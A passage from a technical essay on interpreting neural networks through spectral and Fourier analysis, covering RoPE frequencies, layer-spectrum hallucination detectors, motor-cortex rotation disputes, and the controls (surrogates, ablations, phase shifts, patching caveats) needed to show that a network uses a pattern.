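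A whole layer can even do the opposite of smoothing, as Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) show in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. The residual stream keeps the old value, and learned weights multiply the average before the layer adds it. In their simplified layer, which has no MLP or normalisation, each pattern grows or shrinks by a factor of

$$1+\lambda_H\lambda_A.$$

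Here λ_A measures how well attention preserves the pattern. It is 1 for a constant pattern and smaller for all others. λ_H depends on the learned weights. Suppose λ_A is 0.1 for some fast pattern. If λ_H is 0.5, the constant pattern grows by 50% per layer and the fast one by 5%, so the ratio of constant to fast increases about 70-fold over 12 layers. If λ_H is −0.5, the constant pattern halves in each layer while the fast one shrinks by only 5%, so the activations become less smooth.

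Dovonon and colleagues found that behaviour varies between real models too. Image models trained on the large ImageNet dataset became smoother with depth, a small image model trained on another dataset became less smooth, and a small language model alternated between the two. Averaging across tokens could by itself explain the rise in low-frequency power in DistilBERT, but it may also be how information about the whole review reaches each token.

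### Frequencies that the designers chose

Some waves in attention are part of a model's design. To decide how much to read from an earlier token, a head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. Many models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits both vectors into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head compares the vectors, only the distance r between the tokens matters, and pair m contributes

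$$|q_m|\,|k_m|\cos(g_m r+\varphi_m)$$

to the score, where |q_m| and |k_m| are the lengths of the two pairs and φ_m is the angle between them before the rotation. The designers fix the speeds g_m in advance. In the standard version they run from 1 radian per token, a period of 6.3 tokens, down to about 1/10,000 of a radian, a period of roughly 60,000 tokens. If the keys in a text are similar, attention scores can therefore follow waves at these frequencies even before training.

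Training determines how much the model uses each frequency. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) measured the lengths of the pairs in Gemma 7B on ten quotations from Shakespeare. In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs were much longer on average than the others. This is indirect evidence of use, because a pair's length only sets an upper limit on how much it can contribute.

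Some heads, especially in the first and last layers, mostly use the fastest pairs. Some of these heads always attend to the previous token, regardless of its content. This works if all keys are the same and the query is that key turned by one step. For a token r positions back, the fastest pair then contributes cos(r − 1), which is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. But it rises to 0.96 seven tokens back, where the pair has almost completed a full turn. The second-fastest pair turns by 0.93 radians per token and contributes only 0.76 there. Several pairs together single out the previous token, much as several frequencies single out the right answer in modular addition. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without position encoding cannot produce such a pattern. These heads compute with waves, although the network did not have to learn the frequencies.

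The slowest pairs hardly rotate within an ordinary text, so a head can use them to match tokens by content. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma does this. They also trained 2-billion-parameter models in which some of the slowest pairs don't rotate, and these models did as well as normal ones or better. A slow pair may therefore matter for the content it carries even if its rotation isn't useful.

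### Waves through the layers

Li and colleagues' hallucination detector was inspired by lie detection in people. It keeps only the largest amplitude at a nonzero frequency from each entry's spectrum over the layers, which gives 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. A small network then learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is false.

On four sets of questions, the detector gave a false answer a higher score than a correct one 81% to 87% of the time for Llama and 83% to 95% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The detector beat the best of ten other methods by 1 to 23 percentage points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of those methods, such as measuring how low a probability the model gives the answer, use no labelled examples, unlike the detector.

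A high score doesn't mean that anything oscillates through the layers. Suppose that an entry simply rises by one unit per layer over N layers. Without the 1/√N factor, its amplitude at frequency k is

$$|X_k|=\frac{N}{2\sin(\pi k/N)}.$$

The table gives the values for 32 layers, with each frequency's mirror image included in its share of the power.

| Cycles over the 32 layers (k) | Amplitude | Share of power above frequency zero |
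|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 61% |
| 2 | 82 | 15% |
| 3 | 55 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 4% |
| 16 | 16 | 0.3% |

The transform treats the list as if it repeated forever, so a ramp becomes a sawtooth that jumps back to its starting value after the last layer. The slowest frequency always has the largest amplitude, which is proportional to the ramp's slope, so a detector that uses the largest amplitude of a ramp is using its slope.

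Such trends are common because each layer adds to the residual stream, and its vectors tend to grow. *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that representations change roughly exponentially from layer to layer, rather than in equal steps. If an entry grows by 10% per layer over 32 layers, the slowest wave contains 57% of its power, excluding frequency zero.

Li and colleagues use a four-vector layout in which the small outputs of single steps alternate with the larger totals in the residual stream. This alternation changes which frequency is strongest. If an entry of the residual stream rises evenly from 0 to R, the strongest frequency is one half, with an amplitude of about 31R, compared with 10R for the slowest wave. Apart from the contribution of the small steps, this amplitude is the sum of the entry's values over the layers.

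Li and colleagues tested the transform by replacing it with the largest value of each entry, which gave worse results. They did not compare the transform with a slope or an average, or remove trends first. A detector may not need several layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains linear probes on the activations of one layer at a time and reports that a layer near the middle is enough. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes a more suitable control for methods that compare layers. It gives one version of a detector the same layers without the differences between them, to isolate what the differences add. It also examines whether detectors respond to real hallucinations or to quirks in how researchers built the test questions.

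A detector only needs a feature that correlates with false answers in the situations where people will use it, and a slope can work as well as an oscillation. To claim that an oscillation is part of the model's mechanism, researchers need evidence that removing it would change the model's behavior.

Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, come closer to such a claim. They compare a word such as "crushed" in a literal sentence about a box and a metaphorical one about someone's hopes. They find the direction along which the layers' updates to the word differ most on average, then track the word's representation along that direction through the layers. They analyse the result with a wavelet transform, which uses short bursts of waves to measure how much each scale contributes around each layer. The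 scales range from changes between neighbouring layers to changes across the whole network. The entropy of these contributions is higher when they are spread more evenly across the scales.

In five models with 124 million to 20 billion parameters, entropy was higher for metaphors across several consecutive layers. The difference was small, averaging 0.017 in those layers of GPT-2 Medium, while entropy ranged from 2.2 to 3.1. Pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity showed no such difference.

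The choice of direction weakens this evidence. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose it to separate the metaphors from the literal sentences in the same 25 pairs they then tested. They chose no separate direction for the control pairs, so the comparison favoured metaphor. In a fairer test, they applied the direction from the 25 pairs to 200 pairs of sentences from real texts. Entropy was again higher for metaphors, but at positions 0 to 4 in the network instead of 5 to 13. The effect moved to positions 5 to 10 only after they chose a new direction using the 200 pairs.

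Chakrabarti and colleagues also prove that the entropy stays the same if every layer's update doubles. They conclude that a difference in entropy must reflect how the layers work together. But doubling one layer's update can also change the entropy, and that requires no coordination. The finest wavelet completes a cycle in about 1.3 layers, which is too fast for one value per layer to capture, so it mostly responds to the straight lines that the method draws between layers. Chakrabarti and colleagues leave interventions to future work.

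### What the eigenvalues track

Besides the power-law exponent α, which is larger when the eigenvalues fall more steeply, researchers often summarise an eigenvalue spectrum by its effective dimension. A common measure is the participation ratio

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. In 1,000 dimensions, PR is about 106 if the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent α = 0.8, and about 14 if α = 1.2.

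*Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, NeurIPS 2025) reported exponents below 1 that gradually rise across layers and during fine-tuning. Larger exponents were associated with better generalisation. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) likewise found that fewer principal components explain the same share of the variance in later layers.

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, found the opposite relationship with performance, in which flatter spectra went with lower loss. They trained models from scratch and measured MLP activations just before and after the nonlinear function, which spread the variance over more directions. Over the course of training, the correlation between the effective dimension before the function and the loss was −0.97 or stronger for all eight MLP widths they tested.

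Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Jha and Reagen also compared finished models of different widths and again found mostly strong correlations. But a wider MLP has more dimensions to use and can also predict text better, so width could explain these correlations. Some correlations were weak, such as the 0.03 between the loss and entropy before the function in one comparison of models without the usual normalisation. A higher effective dimension also didn't guarantee a better model. One way of constraining the weights produced an effective dimension above 600 and another about 200, yet the second model predicted text better.

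Part of the disagreement about flat and steep spectra may come from measuring models at different points in training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the last layer of OLMo and Pythia models through training. The effective dimension collapsed, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again, while the loss fell almost steadily. A flatter spectrum can therefore accompany lower loss in one period and higher loss in another. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Most of the improvement on factual questions came during the later contraction.

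Later training also changed the effective dimension, which rose when the researchers trained a model on example answers or human preferences and fell when they rewarded it for verifiably correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the rewarded model did better than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. This fits the idea that its answers had become less varied.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". They reproduced the three periods in a very simple model with only two essential features, which are that some classes are more common than others and that there are fewer dimensions than classes. The periods could therefore arise from uneven word frequencies and a limited number of dimensions, without any process specific to language.

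They also tried keeping only the ten directions with the most variance in the activations, and Pythia-1B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about chance with four options. Removing the top directions instead had little effect, so the directions with the most variance were neither sufficient nor especially important for these questions.

Eigenvalue spectra can still be useful in practice. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that attention outputs occupy relatively few directions, which leaves many features in sparse autoencoders permanently inactive. Initializing the features within those directions reduced the share of inactive features from 87% to below 1%.

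### Different computations, same eigenvalues

Eigenvalues cannot identify a computation, because they stay the same when all the activations are rotated. If R is a rotation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations, the rotated activations have the covariance matrix RΣRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. The network's output stays the same if the next layer's weights undo the rotation, but it may become nonsense if they don't.

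Assigning the same activations to different inputs doesn't change the eigenvalues either, but it can ruin a computation. For example, a network can add numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113, by placing them at 113 points on a circle and adding their angles. If we shuffle the numbers among those points, the angles can add up to the wrong sum.

Conversely, the spectrum can change while the computation stays the same. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and divide its output weights by ten. The variance of the neuron's activation becomes a hundred times larger, but the network's output doesn't change.

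*CAST* (2025) studies layers more directly by estimating a matrix that maps one layer's activations to the next layer's. It uses the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, to describe whether the layer compresses or expands information. The singular values also don't specify those directions, so two layers that do quite different things can have the same singular values.

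### Groups of neurons and the output

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, use a kind of Fourier analysis that includes the network's output. They record only whether each neuron in a layer is on (+1) or off (−1), and treat one of the network's output scores as a function f of this pattern. Products of neurons take the place of waves. For a group S of neurons, the coefficient is

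$$\hat f(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where n is the number of neurons and the sum runs over all on–off patterns x. If the output is x₁x₂, for example, it is +1 when the two neurons agree and −1 when they differ. Neither neuron predicts the output by itself, so both single coefficients are zero, but the coefficient for the pair is 1. A method that scores neurons one at a time could miss this relationship.

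Fifty neurons can form about a quadrillion groups, so the researchers adapted a search algorithm that estimates the total strength of many groups at once and discards the weak ones. They also set f to zero for patterns that never occur in the data, because the network's response to an artificial pattern may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

This creates a new problem, because neurons that always agree in the data become interchangeable. In an example from Reing and colleagues, only four of the 32 patterns of five neurons occur. The output always equals the third neuron, but the fourth neuron always matches the third, and so does the product of the first two. As a result, eight groups have the same coefficient, including the group of all five. The method therefore rejects a neuron if simpler combinations already account for it.

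Reing and colleagues' method recovered each input's importance exactly on small artificial functions with a known answer, while eight standard methods made errors. When the researchers added random inputs that had no effect on the output, their method was no longer exact but still did better than the others. They also applied it to a network that recognises handwritten digits and to a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) trained to recognise emotions.

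The coefficients come closer to showing how the network uses its activations than a spectrum of the activations alone, because they connect groups of neurons to the output. But they come from patterns in the data, not from changes to the network. If two neurons always activate together, the method can keep one and discard the other regardless of which one drives the output. Switching off each neuron separately could show which one does.

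## Which tests separate a mechanism from a by-product?

Comparing a spectral pattern with artificial data can show that the pattern is more than noise. To find out whether the network's output depends on the pattern, a researcher has to change the network. The most demanding test is to alter a wave in a way that should make the network give a specific new answer, and check whether it does.

### How much can noise vary?

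Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, and a researcher adds up their power at each frequency. In pure noise, one entry's power at one frequency has a standard deviation as large as its average. Adding up d independent entries makes the relative variation smaller by a factor of √d, so the total typically varies by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac{1}{64}\approx 1.6\%.$$

A 10% bump is then more than six standard deviations above the average. Even the largest value among 500 frequencies would usually exceed the average by only about 5%.

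The bump may still mean nothing, because the entries of real activations are not independent. The participation ratio is a better guide than d to how many directions effectively contribute. If the variances of the 4,096 principal components follow a power law with exponent 1.2, the participation ratio is about 16. Noise with those variances varies by about 25% from one frequency to the next, so a 10% bump is unremarkable. Drift and smoothness also raise some frequencies, so a fair baseline needs the same smoothness and correlations as the data.

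Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, used a simpler baseline. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with an artificial task. In this task, 100 randomly chosen tokens stand for the numbers 0 to 99, and the model sees two of them followed by the token for their sum modulo 100. To look for waves, they averaged the residual stream over all prompts with the same answer and measured each frequency's share of the variance between these averages. If the variance were spread evenly, each frequency's share would be 2/(P − 1) for modulus P, or 2.0% for P = 100. They counted a frequency as a Fourier mode if its share was more than twice that, and added up the modes over all layers.

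A smooth pattern can easily pass this threshold. If the averages moved along a straight line from answer 0 to answer 99, the three lowest frequencies would pass it, and each layer would appear to have three Fourier modes. The task's design offers better protection than the threshold because the tokens are random. Ordinary text doesn't put them in numerical order, so word statistics can't produce waves along that order.

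Huang and colleagues found more modes in larger models and in models that saw the task more often, and the modes were correlated with high accuracy on new pairs. They report no intervention on these waves, so their results show only that the waves are present. Evidence that networks use them has to come from earlier work.

### Controls that keep more of the data

A researcher makes a phase-shuffled surrogate by taking the Fourier transform of the data, keeping every amplitude, randomizing the phases and transforming back. The surrogate has the same power spectrum as the original, so it can't show whether a peak is real. It can test claims that depend on phase, for example that several peaks are harmonics of one sharp wave. But a single abrupt jump also requires aligned phases, so a significant result doesn't prove that anything repeats.

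Surrogates also have to go through the same processing as the real data. *Increased Phase Cone Turnover in 80–250 Hz Bands*, a study of brain recordings in epilepsy, states this rule but describes shuffling the recordings after filtering them. The shuffle removes the smoothness that the filter introduced, so this control can't show what the filter alone would produce.

Testing an untrained network shows what a method finds before any learning. Darade and Thorat repeated their probes on untrained versions of their digit-finding networks. For the place value B^D, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score, but for the quotient N/B^D at the same token, it closed at most about a third. This control can't detect by-products of training, though. An untrained language model has no circle of months, so the circle passes the test whether or not the trained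 model uses it.

Researchers can also shuffle which input belongs to which activation, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their helix. This exposes methods flexible enough to find the pattern in any data, but it destroys smoothness along with the pattern. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* describes a similar problem in brain recordings. Shuffling the time points keeps the correlations between neurons but destroys the smoothness, and shuffling the task conditions does the opposite.

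### Rotations in the motor cortex

A long dispute about the motor cortex shows how much the choice of control matters. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) recorded neurons in monkeys reaching for targets on a screen. The neurons' combined activity seemed to rotate, even though a reach is not a rhythmic movement.

The researchers averaged each neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same reach and reduced the population to six principal components, which form a vector x. They then used a method called jPCA, which fits the equation

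$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Mx,\qquad M=-M^{T}.$$

The condition on M means that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The rate of change of the squared length of x is therefore 2xᵀMx = 0, so the fitted motion can only be a rotation. The data don't have to obey this equation, so the researchers compared the fit with one that allowed any matrix M. The restricted fit was nearly as good.

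On average, the plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28% of the variance. Activity rotated in the same direction for all reaches, even when the arm moved in opposite directions. Simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity did not produce consistent rotations, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' muscles.

Churchland and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex generates movement from brief oscillations, and that activity before the reach sets their size and phase. In a simple model, the sum of two rotations (for example, at 2.8 Hz and 0.3 Hz) reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of at least 0.97. The model also made an unusual prediction, that rotations should be about as fast in slow reaches as in fast ones. Recordings from two monkeys matched this prediction.

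In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of these data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order in every reach. When they split the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three averages against each other, the curves already looked like rotations.

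They then simulated neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron produced one bell-shaped burst of random height, a millisecond after the neuron before it. jPCA found circles in these data too, as long as the whole sequence began earlier in some conditions than in others. They also used ordinary regression to turn the monkeys' recordings into a circle or a figure of eight. The regression even predicted these shapes for reaches it had not been fitted to, because the neurons behave similarly in all reaches. So success on held-out data doesn't show that a shape is meaningful.

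Dyer and Kording cite this evidence against jPCA, but the simulations support a narrower conclusion. When all the simulated neurons peaked at the same moment, jPCA found no circles. It finds them only when neurons peak in a consistent sequence, and such sequences are common. Lebedev and colleagues point out that neurons may fire one after another because they are connected, share an input, or belong to different stages of processing. They add that jPCA would even find rotations in neurons pooled from different monkeys.

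#### Surrogates with the simple features left in

In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016), Michaels, Dann and Scherberger found that neurons tuned to movement can produce rotations if they respond in sequence, with different delays. They then compared the models with permuted data that kept the correlations, and the results favoured a dynamical system. Lebedev and colleagues obtained rotations from a similar simulation but drew the opposite conclusion about what jPCA reveals.

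In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who had also worked on the 2012 paper, published a more general control. Their method generates artificial recordings that have the same averages and correlations across neurons, times and conditions as the real ones but are otherwise as random as possible. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which applies the method to recordings from people with paralysis, explains that the method tests whether rotations would be surprising given how smooth the data are. Elsayed and Cunningham found that the rotational structure was stronger in the reaching data than in the artificial recordings.

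This answers the objection that smoothness and correlations alone produce the rotations, but not the objection from Lebedev and colleagues. A consistent firing order is a relationship between neurons and times, which the surrogates also lose, so a real sequence should pass the test whatever causes it.

The test can also miss real structure when there are few signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations in neurons were no longer significant when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or limb-movement signals. A failed test in a dozen muscles is therefore weak evidence that muscles lack rotations. The researchers also trained model networks to control an arm with sensory feedback, and these produced rotations even without connections among their neurons.

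The surviving finding is that activity during reaching has an orderly rotational structure beyond what simple correlations predict. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, found no such dynamics when monkeys grasped objects, which is evidence that the analysis doesn't produce rotations from every recording.

It is still unclear whether the rotations drive the muscles. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to activity that moves across the cortex. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found strong rotations in an artificial network trained on a task about colour and motion, and interprets them as a by-product of neurons firing in sequence. More surrogate data can't settle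 this, because the pattern exists under each explanation. To show that the rotations drive movement, researchers would have to change them and predict what happens to the arm.

### Removing waves and keeping only waves

Researchers can directly change the waves in an artificial network. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) did this in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, using small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two invented languages. Each language had its own number tokens, and both languages shared the rest of the network.

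The researchers recorded the MLP's activity for all 12,769 pairs of inputs and arranged it in a 113 × 113 grid, with one row for each first number a and one column for each second number b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform splits this grid into waves in a and b. For addition, they chose the five frequencies with the most power among the waves that depend only on a + b.

They then ran two opposite tests. In the removal test, they deleted only these five components. In the keep-only test, they deleted everything except the five components and the average activity. The removal test rules out the possibility that the components have no effect, and the keep-only test shows whether the rest of that layer's activity is needed.

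| What the models learned | Accuracy with only the five components | Drop in accuracy after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 99.2 points |
| Subtraction | 100% | 99.6 points |
| Addition, trained together with subtraction | 99.2% | 99.3 points |
| Addition, trained together with finding the larger number | 94.1% | 98.7 points |

Each row gives the average of 20 networks, and random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the networks add and subtract with a few waves. The results in the last row are less clear and varied widely between networks. In some networks, addition evidently also relies on activity outside the five components.

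A large drop in accuracy after removing a particular direction should be compared with the drop after removing random ones, because the network may be fragile in general. In a separate experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank deleted eight random directions from the final residual stream, which has 128 dimensions. Networks that had learned only addition lost 0.1 points of accuracy, while those that had also learned to find the larger number lost 23 points on addition.

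Removal also doesn't show what the deleted directions encode. When the researchers deleted the eight main directions for answers in one language, networks trained only on addition lost 98.9 points in the other language. The two languages shared the same few directions, but the numbers were arranged differently within them. Vectors for the same number in the two languages were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015.

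#### When the network compensates

A removal test can also miss a wave that the network uses if another part of the network can do the same job. Zhou and colleagues found that removing short waves from the MLPs had little effect while attention kept its own. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer changed its output in response and partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism unless the researcher also removes the likely back-ups.

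Conversely, a deletion can disturb the network in ways unrelated to the deleted information. Later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and may fail for that reason alone. Replacing a component with its average usually disrupts the network less than setting it to zero, but even averages can create combinations of activations that no real input produces.

Darade and Thorat dealt with this by following their deletions with patches. They first stopped the answer positions from reading the token for the digit position D. Blocking these reads in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking them in layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35%. This suggested that the reads in the early layers mattered, but the drop might have come from putting the network in an unnatural state.

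They therefore left all the reads in place and replaced only what the answer positions read in layer 1 with the corresponding information from a problem with a different D. The networks gave the other problem's answer 68% of the time (43% to 81% across the three networks) and the original answer 25% of the time. A general disturbance would explain wrong answers, but not why most of them were the right answers to the other problem.

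### Changing the phase

For waves, the most specific version of this test is to change the phase. If the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses its five waves in a + b as the algorithm requires, shifting the phase of each wave by 5k/113 of a turn, where k is the wave's frequency, will add 5 to the network's answer.

| Frequency k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
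| Turn needed to add 5, in 113ths of a circle | 70 | 62 | 92 | 97 | 34 |

Full turns make no difference, so 5 × 35 = 175 becomes 175 − 113 = 62. For the inputs 50 and 80, the network should now answer 22 instead of 17. Damage would produce that answer only by chance, about once in 113 attempts. The change also keeps the power at every frequency at its natural level. Turning only one of the five waves would put it out of step with the other four, and the answer might not change.

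The test is harder in a large model. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge Llama's waves tenfold to steer its answers, so their result is weaker evidence that later layers use the waves at normal strength.

A successful prediction is also evidence only about the step that the researcher changed. For example, moving a weekday's representation around its circle tests how a model reads the day, but not how it adds a number of days to it.

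### Patches that create a new route

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that a patch can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route that the network never normally uses. A tiny network is enough to explain the problem. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and it has three hidden entries:

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3.$$

The output equals x and depends on the third entry. The first entry also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second entry would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

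A researcher who doesn't know this might patch along the direction that combines the first two entries equally. Suppose the run being patched has x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and the other run has x = −1. Patching along this direction changes h to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, as if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But the patch has used the difference in the ignored entry to activate the silent one.

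One safeguard is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers can read. Here, that part is the second entry, which is zero in both runs, so the patch no longer has any effect. If the direction had been part of the normal computation, patching the readable part should still have had an effect.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this criterion is too strict. They showed that it also rejects some explanations that most researchers would consider correct, and argued that the illusions found in practice came largely from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The reply weakens the criterion as a general definition of an illusion, but the small example still shows that a correct prediction does not by itself identify the normal route.

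#### A search that can find any algorithm

Distributed alignment search has a related weakness, because it trains the directions until patches along them produce the expected answers. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the search can match any network to any algorithm if it can use any function of the activations instead of a few directions. In one experiment, they perfectly matched models with random weights to an algorithm for a language task that the models could not do.

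This is possible because a sufficiently flexible function can do the computation itself, by recovering the input from the activation, applying the proposed algorithm, and producing a new activation that makes the network give the required output. Success is then weak evidence about what the network does without intervention.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the search to a small number of directions and testing them on new inputs. The proof doesn't cover such searches, and running the same search on an untrained network can show how much the remaining flexibility achieves. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information. A linear search will miss a quantity stored in a more complicated form, and there is no agreed way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

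The success rate also needs a baseline. In a second task, Huang and colleagues trained models to identify which of two tokens stands for the smaller number. They searched for a single direction that encodes the first number and reached a success rate of 96%. But if the numbers are random, replacing the first one leaves the correct answer unchanged two thirds of the time, so a patch that did nothing would score about 67%. The result is still strong, but only the 29 points above that baseline need explaining.

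### The dead salmon

Running many tests can produce false positives even if each test is sound. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because they compared thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a search for spectral peaks across 32 layers and 500 frequencies makes 16,000 comparisons, and at a significance threshold of 1%, noise alone would produce about 160 peaks.

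*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem on a larger scale. It describes how probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and comparing it with specific alternatives.

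A control for a claim about waves should repeat the entire search, including the choice of layer, frequency and direction. A researcher who picks the best of 32 layers in the trained model should do the same in the untrained one. The researcher should also name the rival explanation in advance, since a bag of rules and a set of waves may both predict that deleting a neuron lowers accuracy. More data can't separate two explanations that predict the same result for every test performed.

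The table gives the least that a researcher should do before making each kind of claim.

| Claim | Minimum test | Commonest false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Compare the pattern with data that have the same smoothness, correlations and processing | Smooth or correlated data that look structured next to white noise |
| Readable | Test a simple probe on held-out inputs, and compare it with shuffled labels and an untrained network | A probe that computes the answer itself from information about the input |
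| Used | Change the pattern at its natural strength and check for an answer predicted in advance, with random changes of the same size as a control | Damage from a deletion, or a patch that opens a route the network doesn't normally use |
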